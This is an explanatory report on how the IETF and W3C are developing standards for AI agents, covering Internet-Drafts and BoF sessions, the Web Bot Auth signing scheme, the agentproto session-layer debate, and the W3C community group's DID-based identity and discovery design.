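# AI agent protocols at the IETF and the W3C

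## How the two standards bodies work and how AI agents reached them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publish technical standards that anyone may read and build on for free. The IETF maintains protocols that carry data between machines, including TCP and HTTP. The W3C maintains standards for the Web itself, including the CSS styling language and accessibility rules. Since 2025, participants in both bodies have been working on standards for AI agents, software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for someone by calling tools, websites or other agents. Most of this work is unfinished, and many of the documents look more official than they are.

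### Why agents from different companies need shared rules

*Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025) most often uses the example of booking a trip. A user chats with a travel company's AI agent, settles on a destination and dates, and wants a flight. If the user has accounts with United and Delta, they can authorise the agent to act on both through OAuth, an IETF standard that lets one program use a person's account at another company without learning the password. The agent doesn't know either airline's programming interface in advance, so it must find out what each one offers and how to call it before it can compare fares and book.

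The same errand can be done in other ways. If the travel company has its own contract with the airline, the agent signs in under the company's name. Or the airline may run its own agent, and the travel company's agent hands the user over to it. Rosenberg and Jennings borrow the types of handover from call centres. In a "blind transfer", the first agent drops out of the conversation, perhaps after passing along the transcript. In a "supervised transfer", it notifies the user and then brings in the second agent.

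All of these arrangements depend on agreement between companies that may never have dealt with each other. The airline needs to establish whose software is calling, whether the traveller gave permission, and whether that permission covers spending money as well as looking up fares. Jennings, an engineer at the network equipment maker Cisco, raises similar problems with a restaurant reservation in the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026). The booking service's agent needs the diner's credentials, and the diner will want to limit the information that agent receives. If the restaurant charges for the reservation, the diner has to confirm the payment, and Jennings asks whether standardised confirmations would wear people out with prompts. Jennings sees a need for standards where one organisation's agent connects to another organisation's tools or agents, but little need for them between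 a person and an agent, because each product has its own way of interacting.

Two companies can connect their agents with private code, but writing separate code for each pair soon becomes unmanageable as the number of agents grows. Ten agents make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

### MCP and A2A

Technology companies had produced protocols for AI agents before the standards bodies took up the subject. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. With MCP, a model can open a calendar or create a support ticket itself instead of only listing the steps for a person to carry out. The latest version is dated 28 July 2026.

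Google started Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. According to PyTorchKR's *[A2A 알아보기 1편] A2A 프로토콜* (2026), a guide on a Korean developers' forum, each agent publishes a single JSON document (a structured text file) that lists what it can do, and other agents read it and send requests in a standard form. They do not see the agent's internal plans or tools, a design principle called "opaque execution". A2A reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026.

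The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, now hosts both protocols. Google donated A2A to it, and MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. The protocols complement each other more than they compete, since MCP links an agent to its tools and A2A links agents to each other. Sarker et al. (2026), in a draft submitted to the IETF in July, accept that division but argue that both protocols lack parts that agents need at Internet scale, such as a way to find agents in other organisations and cryptographic proof of who delegated what to whom. Sarker is also a proponent of new IETF work on agents, so the list of gaps is also an argument for that work.

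### The IETF's path, as the agent work has travelled it

The IETF has no members. People take part as individuals, mostly on public mailing lists and at three numbered meetings a year. Working groups do the technical work, each under a charter that sets its scope and deliverables. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the directors who oversee the IETF's technical areas, approves the charters and, later, the documents. Finished standards appear in the permanent RFC series, which also includes other material, so not every RFC is a standard.

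The agent work entered this system at the lowest level on 5 May 2025, when Rosenberg, then at the contact-centre company Five9, and Jennings submitted their framework as an Internet-Draft. Anyone may submit a draft without the IETF's agreement, so submission implies no endorsement. According to the standard notice on the front page, a draft lasts six months and it is inappropriate to cite one "other than as 'work in progress.'" Rosenberg and Jennings wrote that their main aim was to prepare for possible standards activity. They marked the document as informational, so even publication as an RFC would not have made it a standard.

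Newcomers can easily mistake an individual draft for one that a working group has adopted. The header of the May 2025 draft reads "Network Working Group", a conventional label from the early days of the series, although no working group had adopted the draft. The file name is a better guide. An individual draft normally has an author's surname in its file name, as in "draft-rosenberg-ai-protocols", while an adopted draft has "ietf" in that place. All eight related drafts that *AI Protocols* (Jennings, 2026) listed for an IETF audience in March 2026 were individual ones. The first framework lapsed on 6 November 2025. Rosenberg and Jennings, who wrote it, have continued the work in later drafts, the newest of which (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026) expires on 5 January 2027 unless they renew or replace it.

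Rosenberg and Jennings's topic then had two side meetings, which are informal gatherings during an IETF week with no power to decide anything. The first was in July 2025 at the IETF's 123rd meeting in Madrid, and the second was that November at the 124th in Montreal, where Jennings counted 125 people in the room and about as many online. The organisers also circulated a "strawman" charter, a first draft for others to criticise, and the IESG set up a public mailing list called agent2agent. By January 2026 the proposal had also reached W3C mailing lists, where Raggett (2026), who works at the W3C, passed on the charter's plan to use existing protocols such as A2A as the baseline for a new one.

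Theirs was one of several competing efforts. Others dealt with how agents find each other, network architecture for AI, or gateways through which agents would collaborate. The side meetings for these efforts clashed with the regular agenda, so few people could follow them all. The remedy was a BoF (short for "birds of a feather"), a formal session on possible new work. According to the IETF's preview of the July meeting (IETF, 2026), some BoFs test whether a topic has the consensus, energy and tight enough scope for a working group, often with a draft charter to discuss. Others only gauge the community's views.

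CATALIST, the first BoF on the agent efforts as a whole, was of the exploratory type. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the IETF, listed it for 18 March 2026, during the IETF meeting in Shenzhen. In the request for the session, *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)*, Farrel (2026) wrote that it was "explicitly not intended to select between competing proposals". The request set aside an hour for short summaries of the efforts, ten minutes for work at other bodies, and half an hour for discussion of what belonged at the IETF at all. CATALIST gave the work a place on the official agenda, which side meetings lack, but did not raise the standing of any proposal.

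The attempt to form a working group followed in the summer. In *Agent Communication Protocols*, Krishnan (2026) requested a BoF under the short name "agentproto" on behalf of nine proponents, including employees of Cisco, Alibaba, Nokia, Huawei and China Mobile. Krishnan submitted the first version on 17 May 2026, and the IETF approved the request on 11 June, but only for a two-hour session. The session took place in Vienna on 23 July, the same week as two other agent-related BoFs. The proponents had expected 200 people, and the IETF recorded 368.

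In a show of hands, 154 participants favoured forming a group with the proposed charter and 51 opposed it, although a large majority judged the initial scope incorrect. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) describe these counts as non-binding. The IETF determines consensus on its mailing lists, where people who missed the meeting can object, so the chairs took both the results and the charter text there.

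After a successful BoF, a proposed working group must still go through several steps, which the IETF sets out in a guide for its area directors. The responsible director posts a draft charter for open discussion and then puts it before the IESG. If at least one IESG member votes "Yes" and none blocks it, the charter goes out for public comment, normally for ten days, and then returns to the IESG for a second vote. When the process goes well, it can take about three months, as it did for DAWN, another of the Vienna BoFs. DAWN held its session on 21 July. The IESG's *WG Review* (2026) then invited comments until 31 August, noting that the IESG "has not made any determination yet". The approved charter, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), is dated 22 October, and the working group is active. It covers only how a client finds an AI agent and learns basic public facts about it,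 such as its address and the protocol it uses. Identity management and all communication after that first contact are out of scope.

DAWN can now adopt drafts and take them towards becoming standards. The IETF status page for *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* read "Not chartered yet" on 2 July 2026, three weeks before the group's BoF. DAWN's October charter names AGENTPROTO as an example of the AI-related working groups with which DAWN will coordinate, and in November the agenda for another IETF BoF, on auditing what agents do, listed it under related work. Neither mention shows that the group has been chartered. A "WG Action" announcement, which the IETF sends out once the IESG has given final approval, would confirm it.

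### Community groups at the W3C

Unlike the IETF, the W3C is a membership organisation. Its standards, called Recommendations, come from working groups, which it charters after its members have reviewed the proposal. Member representatives do most of the work, alongside invited experts. The W3C also hosts community groups, which are far easier to start and join, but their reports are not W3C standards.

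The AI Agent Protocol Community Group is of this lighter type. Gaowei Chang proposed it on 8 May 2025, three days after Rosenberg and Jennings submitted their draft to the IETF. According to the W3C's *Proposed Group* notice of that day, a group needs only five supporters, each with a W3C account, to launch. The group launched that month, with Chang as one of the five. The W3C's mailing-list index for November 2025 includes a message on the group's own list seeking "1 more supporter" for another community group, on how agents communicate meaning.

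The W3C's *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* aims to develop protocols by which agents "discover, identify, and collaborate efficiently across the Web". Its scope includes identity, descriptions of what agents can do, and encryption. The group meets online every two weeks, and its drafts include a use-case document, a protocol and a white paper. Its page says that it "will publish Specifications", but these would not in themselves be W3C standards. On the same page, the W3C notes that its hosting of the group "does not imply endorsement of the activities", and that such groups do not necessarily represent the views of its members or staff. For the group's protocol to become a W3C Recommendation, a working group whose charter covers it would have to take it through the full review process.

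A community group report and an individual Internet-Draft therefore have about the same weight. Each records what its authors want and appears on a respected standards body's website under that body's name.

### Three questions

In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, a consultant's survey of the field from October, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between the two bodies than one might expect, because groups with "AI" in their descriptions are often working on different problems. The problems that concern agents come down to three questions. The first is how a website can tell which bot or agent has sent it a request, which the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is addressing with signed requests. Identifying agents was still a recurring theme when the IETF met in San Francisco in November 2026, and afterward, in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify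 an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asked what it would mean for the people the agents act for. The second question is how agents talk once they have found each other, which both agentproto and the W3C group want to answer. The third is who should write the rules, given that a foundation funded by technology companies already hosts MCP and A2A.

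## How a website can check which bot or agent is calling

Websites mostly judge automated visitors by the name they give and the network address they call from. The name is in the User-Agent header, a line of text sent with a web request, and the sender can write anything there. At a BoF in Madrid in July 2025, Casey Gowrie of the hosting company Vercel described bots that pose as Google's crawler, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. Even an honest agent that drives a Chromium browser may have to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, although its operator also wants sites to recognise the agent.

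Network (IP) addresses are harder to fake, so some operators publish lists of the addresses their bots use. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the IETF draft that proposes a replacement, explains why these lists are unreliable. Many operators rent computers from a cloud platform that owns the addresses, so an address doesn't reliably identify the business currently using it. Operators could buy their own block of addresses, but this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its last owner.

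Chris Needham of the BBC told the Madrid session that few bots publish their network details, and that their names and addresses keep changing. Bots made 23% of the requests to bbc.com, although the BBC already had a robots.txt file, which websites use to ask named crawlers to stay away. Vercel was verifying more than 100 bots and had to maintain a library of the different methods they required, which smaller companies may not have the staff to do.

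### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth, the method from the IETF working group of the same name, gives the site a cryptographic signature it can verify. It builds on RFC 9421, an existing standard for signing chosen parts of a web message. The working group's draft of 1 September 2026 describes the following process.

The operator of a bot or agent generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and puts the public key in a file at a fixed place on its own domain, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that can be verified with the public key. Before the agent sends a request, its software signs selected parts of the request, adds an expiry time, and names the domain that hosts the key file in the `Signature-Agent` header.

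The site reads that header, fetches the file, picks out the right key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key so that it doesn't have to fetch the file again for later requests from the same agent. The site and the operator don't need to have been in contact before. A site can also leave the checking to a company that handles its traffic, such as a content delivery network.

In Meunier and Major's example, an agent asks `origin.example.com` for the page at `/path/to/resource`. Three extra headers accompany the request:

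| Header | Content in the example | Function |
|---|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | The address of `signer.example.com` | Where to find the public key |
| `Signature-Input` | `@authority` and `signature-agent`; `created=1700000000`; `expires=1700011111`; `keyid="ba3e64=="`; `tag="web-bot-auth"` | Which parts the signature covers, how long it is valid, and which key made it |
| `Signature` | `abc==` (shortened) | The signature itself |

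`@authority` stands for the domain the agent is calling. The two times are 11,111 seconds apart, so this signature is valid for a little over three hours. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours.

If someone alters the domain or the Signature-Agent header in transit, the check fails. But the signature in the example does not cover the page's path or the type of request, so someone with a copy of the request could ask the same site for a different page and still pass the check. An operator can prevent this by signing the path and request type as well, which Meunier and Major recommend but do not require. To protect the body of a request, the operator must also add and sign a digest, a short fingerprint of the content. Meunier and Major left the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and a compulsory digest would force agents to hold content in memory that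 they could otherwise stream.

An exact copy of the request also passes until the three hours are up, though only at the same site, because the signature covers the domain. A site can prevent this with a nonce, a number that the agent uses once and the site records. Sites can choose whether to require nonces, and can refuse a repeated signature and ask for a new one. A request that arrives after the expiry time is invalid, and the site can block it or treat it like any other unidentified visitor. Meunier and Major distinguish this from an "unverified" result, which can occur when the server with the key file is down, and advise sites to treat an unverified result as one clue among several.

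The key file creates its own impersonation risk. According to the IETF (2025) minutes, Jonathan Hoyland pointed out at the group's November 2025 meeting in Montreal that anyone can host anyone else's public key. Copying a public key doesn't let anyone sign with it, but a site could still be fooled if it stores keys without recording where each came from. An attacker could have the site fetch a key from the attacker's own domain, then send a request signed with that key but naming a well-known company in the Signature-Agent header. The site would find the key in its store and attribute the request to the company, which would have no way to notice. The September draft therefore requires sites to look up each key together with the address that published it.

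The draft provides no way to revoke a stolen private key. The operator can delete the matching public key from its file, but sites that hold a copy of the file will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their copy. In the draft's sample file, a copy is valid for a day.

### From Cloudflare's draft to a working-group document

The idea grew out of a side meeting in Bangkok. Meunier (2025) set out the first version in May 2025 in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*. Meunier works at Cloudflare, a content delivery and security company whose customers ask it to block or admit bots. On 15 May, Meunier presented the draft and a companion draft on the key file to the IETF's HTTP group, with a live demonstration.

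Two months later, the Madrid BoF voted 120 to 1, with 6 expressing no opinion, that the IETF was the right place for the work. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Authentication*, a request for a follow-up session, some participants worried about the scope of the work and whether anyone could implement it, and a two-hour side meeting that week led to several changes in the proposed charter. The IESG approved the charter on 23 October.

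Twelve days after that, in Montreal, several participants asked the group to define the problem before discussing solutions. The two chairs dropped the detailed presentations. One of them, David Schinazi, conceded that many in the room disagreed with the charter and that another BoF might have been wise. The agenda for an online meeting the following year (IETF, 2026) still began with use cases, followed by two competing designs.

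By June 2026 the draft had a second author, Sandor Major of Google. Meunier and Major posted a version that month that was still informational. Over the summer they merged the companion draft into it and proposed the combined draft for the standards track. The working group's first version appeared on 1 September, according to the IETF's history page for *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). That version expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates it.

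The Web Bot Auth group is well behind its timetable. Its charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, set April 2026 as the deadline for sending the IESG two sets of specifications, one for authentication and one for conveying more information about bots. Operational guidance was due by 31 August. The group adopted its signing draft on 1 September, and adoption comes well before submission to the IESG. In early September, the page listed no documents for any of the three milestones.

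*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a "card", a structured file in which an operator states who it is, what its bot is for, how often it expects the bot to send requests, and which keys the bot uses. It also proposes a public registry of the fields that a card may contain. The May version was an individual draft, and Meunier and Major still cited the proposal as one in September. Needham had told the Madrid session that the BBC would like to know whether a bot is gathering training data or answering someone's question, because it could license the two uses differently. An operator could state this in a card, but the group's charter rules out a standard vocabulary for bots' intentions, so two operators could describe the same activity in different words.

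### Who signs today

Large companies have begun to use signatures. In July 2025 Vercel was already using public-key signatures for its internal bots and had proposed them to others, and OpenAI's speaker in Madrid said the company wanted to identify its agents so that sites could let them in. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bot-protection company DataDome found signatures on some requests from Meta's Muse agent and its Meta-WebIndexer crawler from about 12 October 2026. Meta had not announced the change. At the end of the month few of the requests were signed, so a site that received an unsigned request in Muse's name still couldn't tell whether it was genuine.

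Figures for automated traffic are easier to find than figures for signed traffic, and they depend heavily on what people count. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) put machines' share of requests at 57.4% in September. Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare told the Madrid session that 30% of traffic was neither human nor from a browser, and also that automated traffic had overtaken human traffic in 2024. None of these figures measures adoption of signing, about which Meunier and Major say only that most web requests carry no signature. They expect sites to keep their existing address checks while the method spreads.

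### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a given address signed the covered parts of the request, but it is no evidence that the operator is honest. A fraudster who registers a plausible domain can publish a key and sign every request correctly. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. The protocol is therefore more useful for admitting known bots than for keeping bad ones out.

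A signature also does not show whether the agent has permission to do what it is attempting, or whom it is working for. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice, whose agent fetches a page through a browser that another company runs remotely. The agent and the browser each sign the request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. The site can verify that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it, or what Alice wanted.

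In the flight-booking case from Rosenberg and Jennings, an airline could use Web Bot Auth to recognise the travel company's software on the airline's public website, but it would still not know whether the traveller had agreed to spend the money. The working group's charter covers only websites intended for people, so its method is not meant for an agent that uses the airline's programming interface or talks to the airline's own agent.

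### The gatekeeper objection

Many of the objections in Montreal concerned what would happen if signing worked. Daniel Gillmor described a bot run by Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, which needs to see the prices an anonymous shopper would. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices or block it. Samuel Schlesinger found the case very compelling and thought it would be bad if the group's work let a site do this. Gillmor also expected that, even with signing, sites would keep trying to block unwanted bots and the bots would keep trying to evade them, so the main effect of signing would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers".

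Alissa Cooper, a former chair of the IETF, argued that sites care about a bot's behaviour and that identity is a poor stand-in for it. She said that commercial operators would be fine and that the group should think about independent operators with few resources. Nottingham, who had presented the case for the work in Madrid, acknowledged that reputations build up over time and that this could concentrate the bot business in a few companies. Even with a valid signature, a new crawler would have no history for sites to judge.

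Checking could also become concentrated, because sites that can't verify signatures themselves may leave the job to a content delivery network, whose default settings then determine which bots get in. Vercel's bot protection was already blocking unverified bots automatically in July 2025, though Gowrie described the company as neutral and said that its customers make the decisions. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble (2026) defended automated access to public information as a central value of the open internet. Noble pointed to the tools that depend on crawling to find, preserve and analyse material online.

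Meunier answered in Montreal that the proposal had jumped to a solution, but that it was also meant to get bots fair access to the internet. In the September draft, Meunier and Major make a fuller case for access, arguing that an operator needs only a domain and a key, without approval from a central authority or a deal with each site. They also write that a missing signature is not evidence about the sender, and that their document gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

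This reply addresses the concern about the cost of signing better than the concern about pressure to sign. Publishing a key is cheaper than buying a block of addresses, so a small operator willing to identify itself may well be better off. But the draft lets each site refuse unsigned requests, and sites can justify this more easily once enough of the large bots sign. The charter requires the group to address the effects on the web's openness in its operational guidance, which was due in August.

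*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes an alternative that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit the number of requests, without tying any request to a specific sender. A bot like Gillmor's price-checker could then stay anonymous. Eric Rescorla, who wrote the current version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, had argued in Montreal that the group should protect sites from heavy traffic without discriminating between particular bots. The agenda for the group's July meeting gave the anonymous design and the signing draft 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026). However, the group has adopted only the signing draft, and the July version of the Rescorla and Barnes design is an individual draft.

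### Delegation and the person behind the agent

Other groups handle most questions of permission. The IETF's OAuth group maintains OAuth, the standard for account access in the flight-booking case. In May 2026 the IESG invited comments on a new charter for the group, the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* (2026), which describes OAuth as a delegation protocol. The group held a series of online meetings in September and planned more for October. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the group was examining whether long-standing assumptions still hold when software acts with less direct human involvement. The proposals under discussion included both individual drafts and adopted ones.

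The WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) works on how running programs prove their identity to each other. At the San Francisco meeting in November, it held a joint session with the OAuth group on what a "client identifier" in OAuth identifies. Flanagan explains that people have often not distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. This matters when an agent creates a subagent to do part of a task, such as making a booking. The service that the subagent calls may need to identify the product, identify the particular copy, or only check that the subagent is authorized to make the booking.

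AUDIT, the BoF in San Francisco, addressed how to trace what agents have done. Kühlewind (2026) argued in the session request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, that existing logs capture separate events but do not connect them across organisations. If an agent buys the wrong ticket, the airline's log shows a purchase and the travel company's log shows an instruction, but nobody can easily establish who started the chain or how the permissions changed between steps. The proponents, who came from Ericsson and Microsoft, among others, wanted a common format for audit records, and additions to HTTP and possibly OAuth that would carry the necessary context from one service to the next.

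AUDIT's proponents asked for a session that could lead to a working group. The IETF agenda set aside 30 minutes for open discussion of the charter and 10 minutes for questions to the room, but it does not include the answers. AUDIT will remain a proposal unless the IESG approves a charter.

Flanagan, who followed these sessions, sees a danger in this kind of traceability. An agent's instructions could reveal far more about someone than a list of the airline websites they visited, including a medical condition, a fixed budget, and a job interview they want to hide from their employer. No single service needs all of these details, but shared identifiers could let several services combine them. An audit record that links a traveller's intent to each later action would help settle who should pay for a mistake, but it could also expose these details if its designers don't limit what it records.

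Even a plain signature can expose a user, depending on who runs the agent. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role, because a key tied to one person makes that person easy to track. An agent on a large provider's service can sign under the provider's address, along with every other customer's agent. But in their example, Alice's agent publishes its key at `agent.alice.example`, so every site it visits can recognise it as hers.

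## Two attempts at a common protocol between agents

Once a service has recognised an agent, the two programs still have to communicate. The agentproto proponents at the IETF and the AI Agent Protocol Community Group at the W3C both want a common protocol for this. The IETF proponents concentrated on keeping a long exchange in order, while the W3C group has written mostly about the earlier steps, in which agents prove their identity, describe what they do and find each other.

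### A layer beneath MCP and A2A

The agentproto proponents would keep MCP and A2A to define tool calls and messages between agents. They would add an "agent session" layer beneath these protocols and above the transport protocols that move the data. A session is an exchange that two or more parties can start, pause, resume and end. The transport protocols include QUIC, which carries the newest version of HTTP, and Media over QUIC (MoQ), which the IETF is developing for live audio and video.

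At the Vienna BoF, Suresh Krishnan and Cullen Jennings of Cisco and Dapeng Liu of Alibaba used the example of a business trip to explain the need for a common protocol. According to the IETF's draft minutes, the user in their example says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The user's agent might have passed the hotel booking to another company's agent, which has called a payment service, while the airline's agent is still sending documents. The cancellation then has to reach the hotel's agent and the payment service promptly, even if a large file is already on its way, and without disturbing the airline's work.

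The presenters argued that HTTP can't do this because it is stateless, meaning that it handles each request separately and has no way to mark several requests as parts of one trip. WebSocket, another web protocol, keeps a two-way connection open but sends everything in a single stream, so it can't put a cancellation ahead of a file transfer or close one part of an exchange while the rest continues. The presenters called MoQ promising but noted that it has no features specific to agents. Their slides, which the IETF published, also describe conversations that mix live speech, typed chat and bulk data, each of which tolerates a different delay.

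Hesham Moussa and Arashmid Akhavain of Huawei argued that the new layer should also manage context, the information that ties each message to its task. An agent working on two trips, for example, needs to know which hotel confirmation belongs to which trip. They wanted the layer to restore an agent's context after a crash, let a person rejoin after losing the connection, catch agents stuck in a loop, and give each subtask only its own part of the context. They said that MCP, A2A and similar frameworks each manage context in their own way, which would lead to fragmentation without a shared layer.

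The proposed charter turned this into a standards-track session protocol that would carry model context, tool results and chat messages in both directions. It also called for a "framework" document on how the protocol fits with other groups' work on identity, discovery and transport, and for informational documents on use cases and gaps. Much of the early drafting concerned transport. The IETF's document list in late July had twelve related drafts, all of them individual drafts, and six had "moq" in their file names.

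### The objections in Vienna

The minutes are a draft, and the speaker names are provisional. Orie Steele, one of the two chairs, used an AI agent to compile the minutes from the note-takers' text, the slides and the session's chat. Participants raised several of the sharpest objections in the chat.

Richard Barnes, co-author of the anonymous alternative to Web Bot Auth, thought this looked like a problem for applications rather than for a protocol. He asked for an example of such a session layer working in a less changeable setting, and observed that established protocols such as HTTP, SSH and the email protocol SMTP have no pause and resume. Mark Nottingham asked why building this into the protocol would be better than letting the agents manage it themselves. Online shops already take the second approach, using their own software to keep track of a shopping basket because HTTP doesn't.

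The proponents' best answer is that a shop controls its own basket, whereas the trip involves several companies. If each company invents its own cancellation message, the user's agent has to support them all. The companies do need to agree on a message, but they could do that within A2A. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has identifiers for tasks and their results, and a context identifier that agents working towards the same goal can share. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their protocols on a new IETF layer when those protocols already handle sessions and context at scale.

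Maxwell Gerber told the chat that the next MCP specification would remove sessions from the protocol, along with the `Mcp-Session-Id` header that linked a client's requests. In a stateless design, each request contains what the server needs to answer it, so any copy of the server can respond, and an operator can add copies as traffic grows. Gerber asked how a new session layer would interact with such a protocol, but later acknowledged that the word "session" might mean different things to the two communities. Thomas McCarthy-Howe replied that MCP's statelessness made no difference to the proposed layer. Jonathan Rosenberg cited the difficulties MCP had had with sessions as evidence for a new protocol, which could offer them and still let operators add servers freely. Those difficulties can equally support Barnes and Nottingham, since MCP's developers chose to leave sessions to the software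 on either side.

Stephen Farrell's objection was about authorisation. In the trip example, the payment service needs evidence that the traveller agreed to the charge, although the request reaches it through two other agents. Farrell expected authorisation information to build up at each step, and worried that this was very complicated and that nobody had a proof of concept for handling it safely. Farrell suggested waiting for others to produce one before deciding which gaps the IETF should fill. Krishnan expected the OAuth group to deal with authorisation. Jennings, a proponent, conceded that some of the use cases may not be solvable with reasonable security today.

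### From "session" to "context propagation"

To rescue the idea, Ted Hardie suggested that the charter instead describe a signalling protocol to set up and manage "context propagation" across trust boundaries. He reasoned that older call-setup protocols, such as SIP for internet telephony and WebRTC for calls in a browser, connect one endpoint to another, whereas here the context has to follow a person or task from one device, company or medium to the next. The new description might also reassure MCP and A2A developers that the IETF did not intend to replace their protocols.

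Rosenberg agreed and described the basic operations: start a context, add speech, video or text to it, pause it, resume it, and manage it across devices. In the trip example, the hotel and the flight could then belong to one context even if the traveller began on a laptop and cancelled by phone. Hardie also wanted to keep the token that identifies which trip a request belongs to separate from the one that authorises an action. A hotel's agent may need to link a message to the trip, but being able to do so should not let it charge the traveller's card.

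Brian Trammell warned that "context propagation" would confuse AI researchers, for whom context usually means the text a model works from. Trammell said that agents are just programs that communicate with each other, and that what is new is how rapidly their connections and deployments change. Trammell asked for the smallest set of primitives, or basic operations, that would make this work. One candidate was an identifier that agents pass to each other under simple rules. The IETF could define the identifier's meaning so that it fits into A2A.

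Trammell's version is the easiest to defend against the objections, because it doesn't change MCP or A2A and implementers would have little to build. It would also do much less than the original proposal. With a shared identifier, the hotel's agent and the payment service can tell which trip a cancellation concerns, but the identifier doesn't move that cancellation ahead of a large file.

Participants disagreed even more about the framework document. Hardie wanted the group to write it first, Trammell wanted it to serve only as a reference for terms, and Farrell suggested dropping it. Eliot Lear recalled an earlier IETF framework that arguably nobody had deployed.

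### The poll and the group's status

The chairs then put eight questions to the room, the last of which they added during the session. The IETF's draft minutes give these results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
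| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Participants in this non-binding poll could consistently vote for a group and against its scope, because the question about forming the group referred only to a charter "based on" the draft. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, another proponent, cautioned people not to read "is it correct" as "is it complete". The answers on implementation are a weaker sign of support, since only 110 of the 368 people present answered and fewer than half of those said yes, whereas 137 had offered to write or review documents.

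Charles Eckel, the responsible area director, promised a new mailing list and welcomed changes to the charter. According to Liu, someone from MCP had already proposed one. Whether the IESG has since chartered the group, and with what scope, is unconfirmed.

DAWN, the discovery proposal, also faced doubts about its scope. According to the IETF (2026) minutes of its BoF, Rosenberg called internet-wide discovery unsolvable, and Eric Rescorla called it implausible. The final charter leaves it out and limits the group to finding agents on a local network, within an organisation, or between parties that already trust each other.

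### The W3C group's design

The W3C group's design comes largely from the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project begun by Gaowei Chang, who now chairs the group with Song Xu. The group's first draft, published on 23 May 2025, was titled "Agent Network Protocol White Paper" (W3C, 2025). The first protocol draft followed on 19 August (W3C, 2025). It uses ANP's identity method and ANP's standard address for lists of agents, and one of its sample files takes its vocabulary from the ANP website. The white paper by the W3C AI Agent Protocol Community Group offers a "neutral overview" of MCP, A2A, ANP and two other protocols, although the group based its own work on ANP.

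Each agent in this design has a decentralised identifier (DID), a type of identifier that the W3C has standardised. A DID points to a file containing the holder's public keys, and no single authority has to issue it. In the June 2026 version of the protocol draft, the W3C Community Group gives the example `did:wba:agent.example.com:alice`, which points to a file at `https://agent.example.com/alice/did.json`. The `wba` method ties each identifier to a web domain, so whoever controls the domain controls the file. The white paper compares this to email, where Gmail and Outlook each manage their own accounts but their users can write to each other.

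When the agent first contacts a service, its software signs four items: the identifier, the time, a one-time number and the service's domain. The service fetches the public key from the agent's file, checks the signature and may return an access token. The agent then sends this token with later requests instead of signing each one, as it would with Web Bot Auth. In the draft's example, the token lasts a day. Tokens reduce the service's work, but anyone who steals one may be able to use it until it expires. The draft suggests, but does not require, extra protection such as tying the token to a network address.

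The agent's file can link to a description, which gives the agent's name, what it does, and the interfaces through which others can use it. An interface may be structured, like a conventional programming interface, or it may accept ordinary language. A company can list its agents' public descriptions at `/.well-known/agent-descriptions` on its domain, where any agent that knows the domain can read them. An agent can also submit its description to a search service, so that others can find it without knowing the domain.

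The draft gives much less detail on how two agents agree on a message format. The calling agent should prefer a structured interface if one meets its needs, and otherwise use ordinary language. If the agents have to negotiate a format, the draft names a "Meta-Protocol" and states that negotiation can build on the results of discovery, but it gives no procedure. The introduction, design goals and architecture overview were still marked "TODO". Two travel agents that followed the June draft could identify each other and read each other's descriptions, but they would still need something like A2A, or an interface that one of them had published, to book a room.

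The white paper uses the example of a trip to argue that DIDs suit agents better than OAuth does. With OAuth, a personal agent's platform would have to register in advance with each travel service, or the platform and the services would all have to trust a common identity provider. With DIDs, a new service can join by putting a file on its domain. This makes first contact easier, but a valid DID file, like a valid Web Bot Auth signature, doesn't prove that the hotel is honest or that the traveller has agreed to pay.

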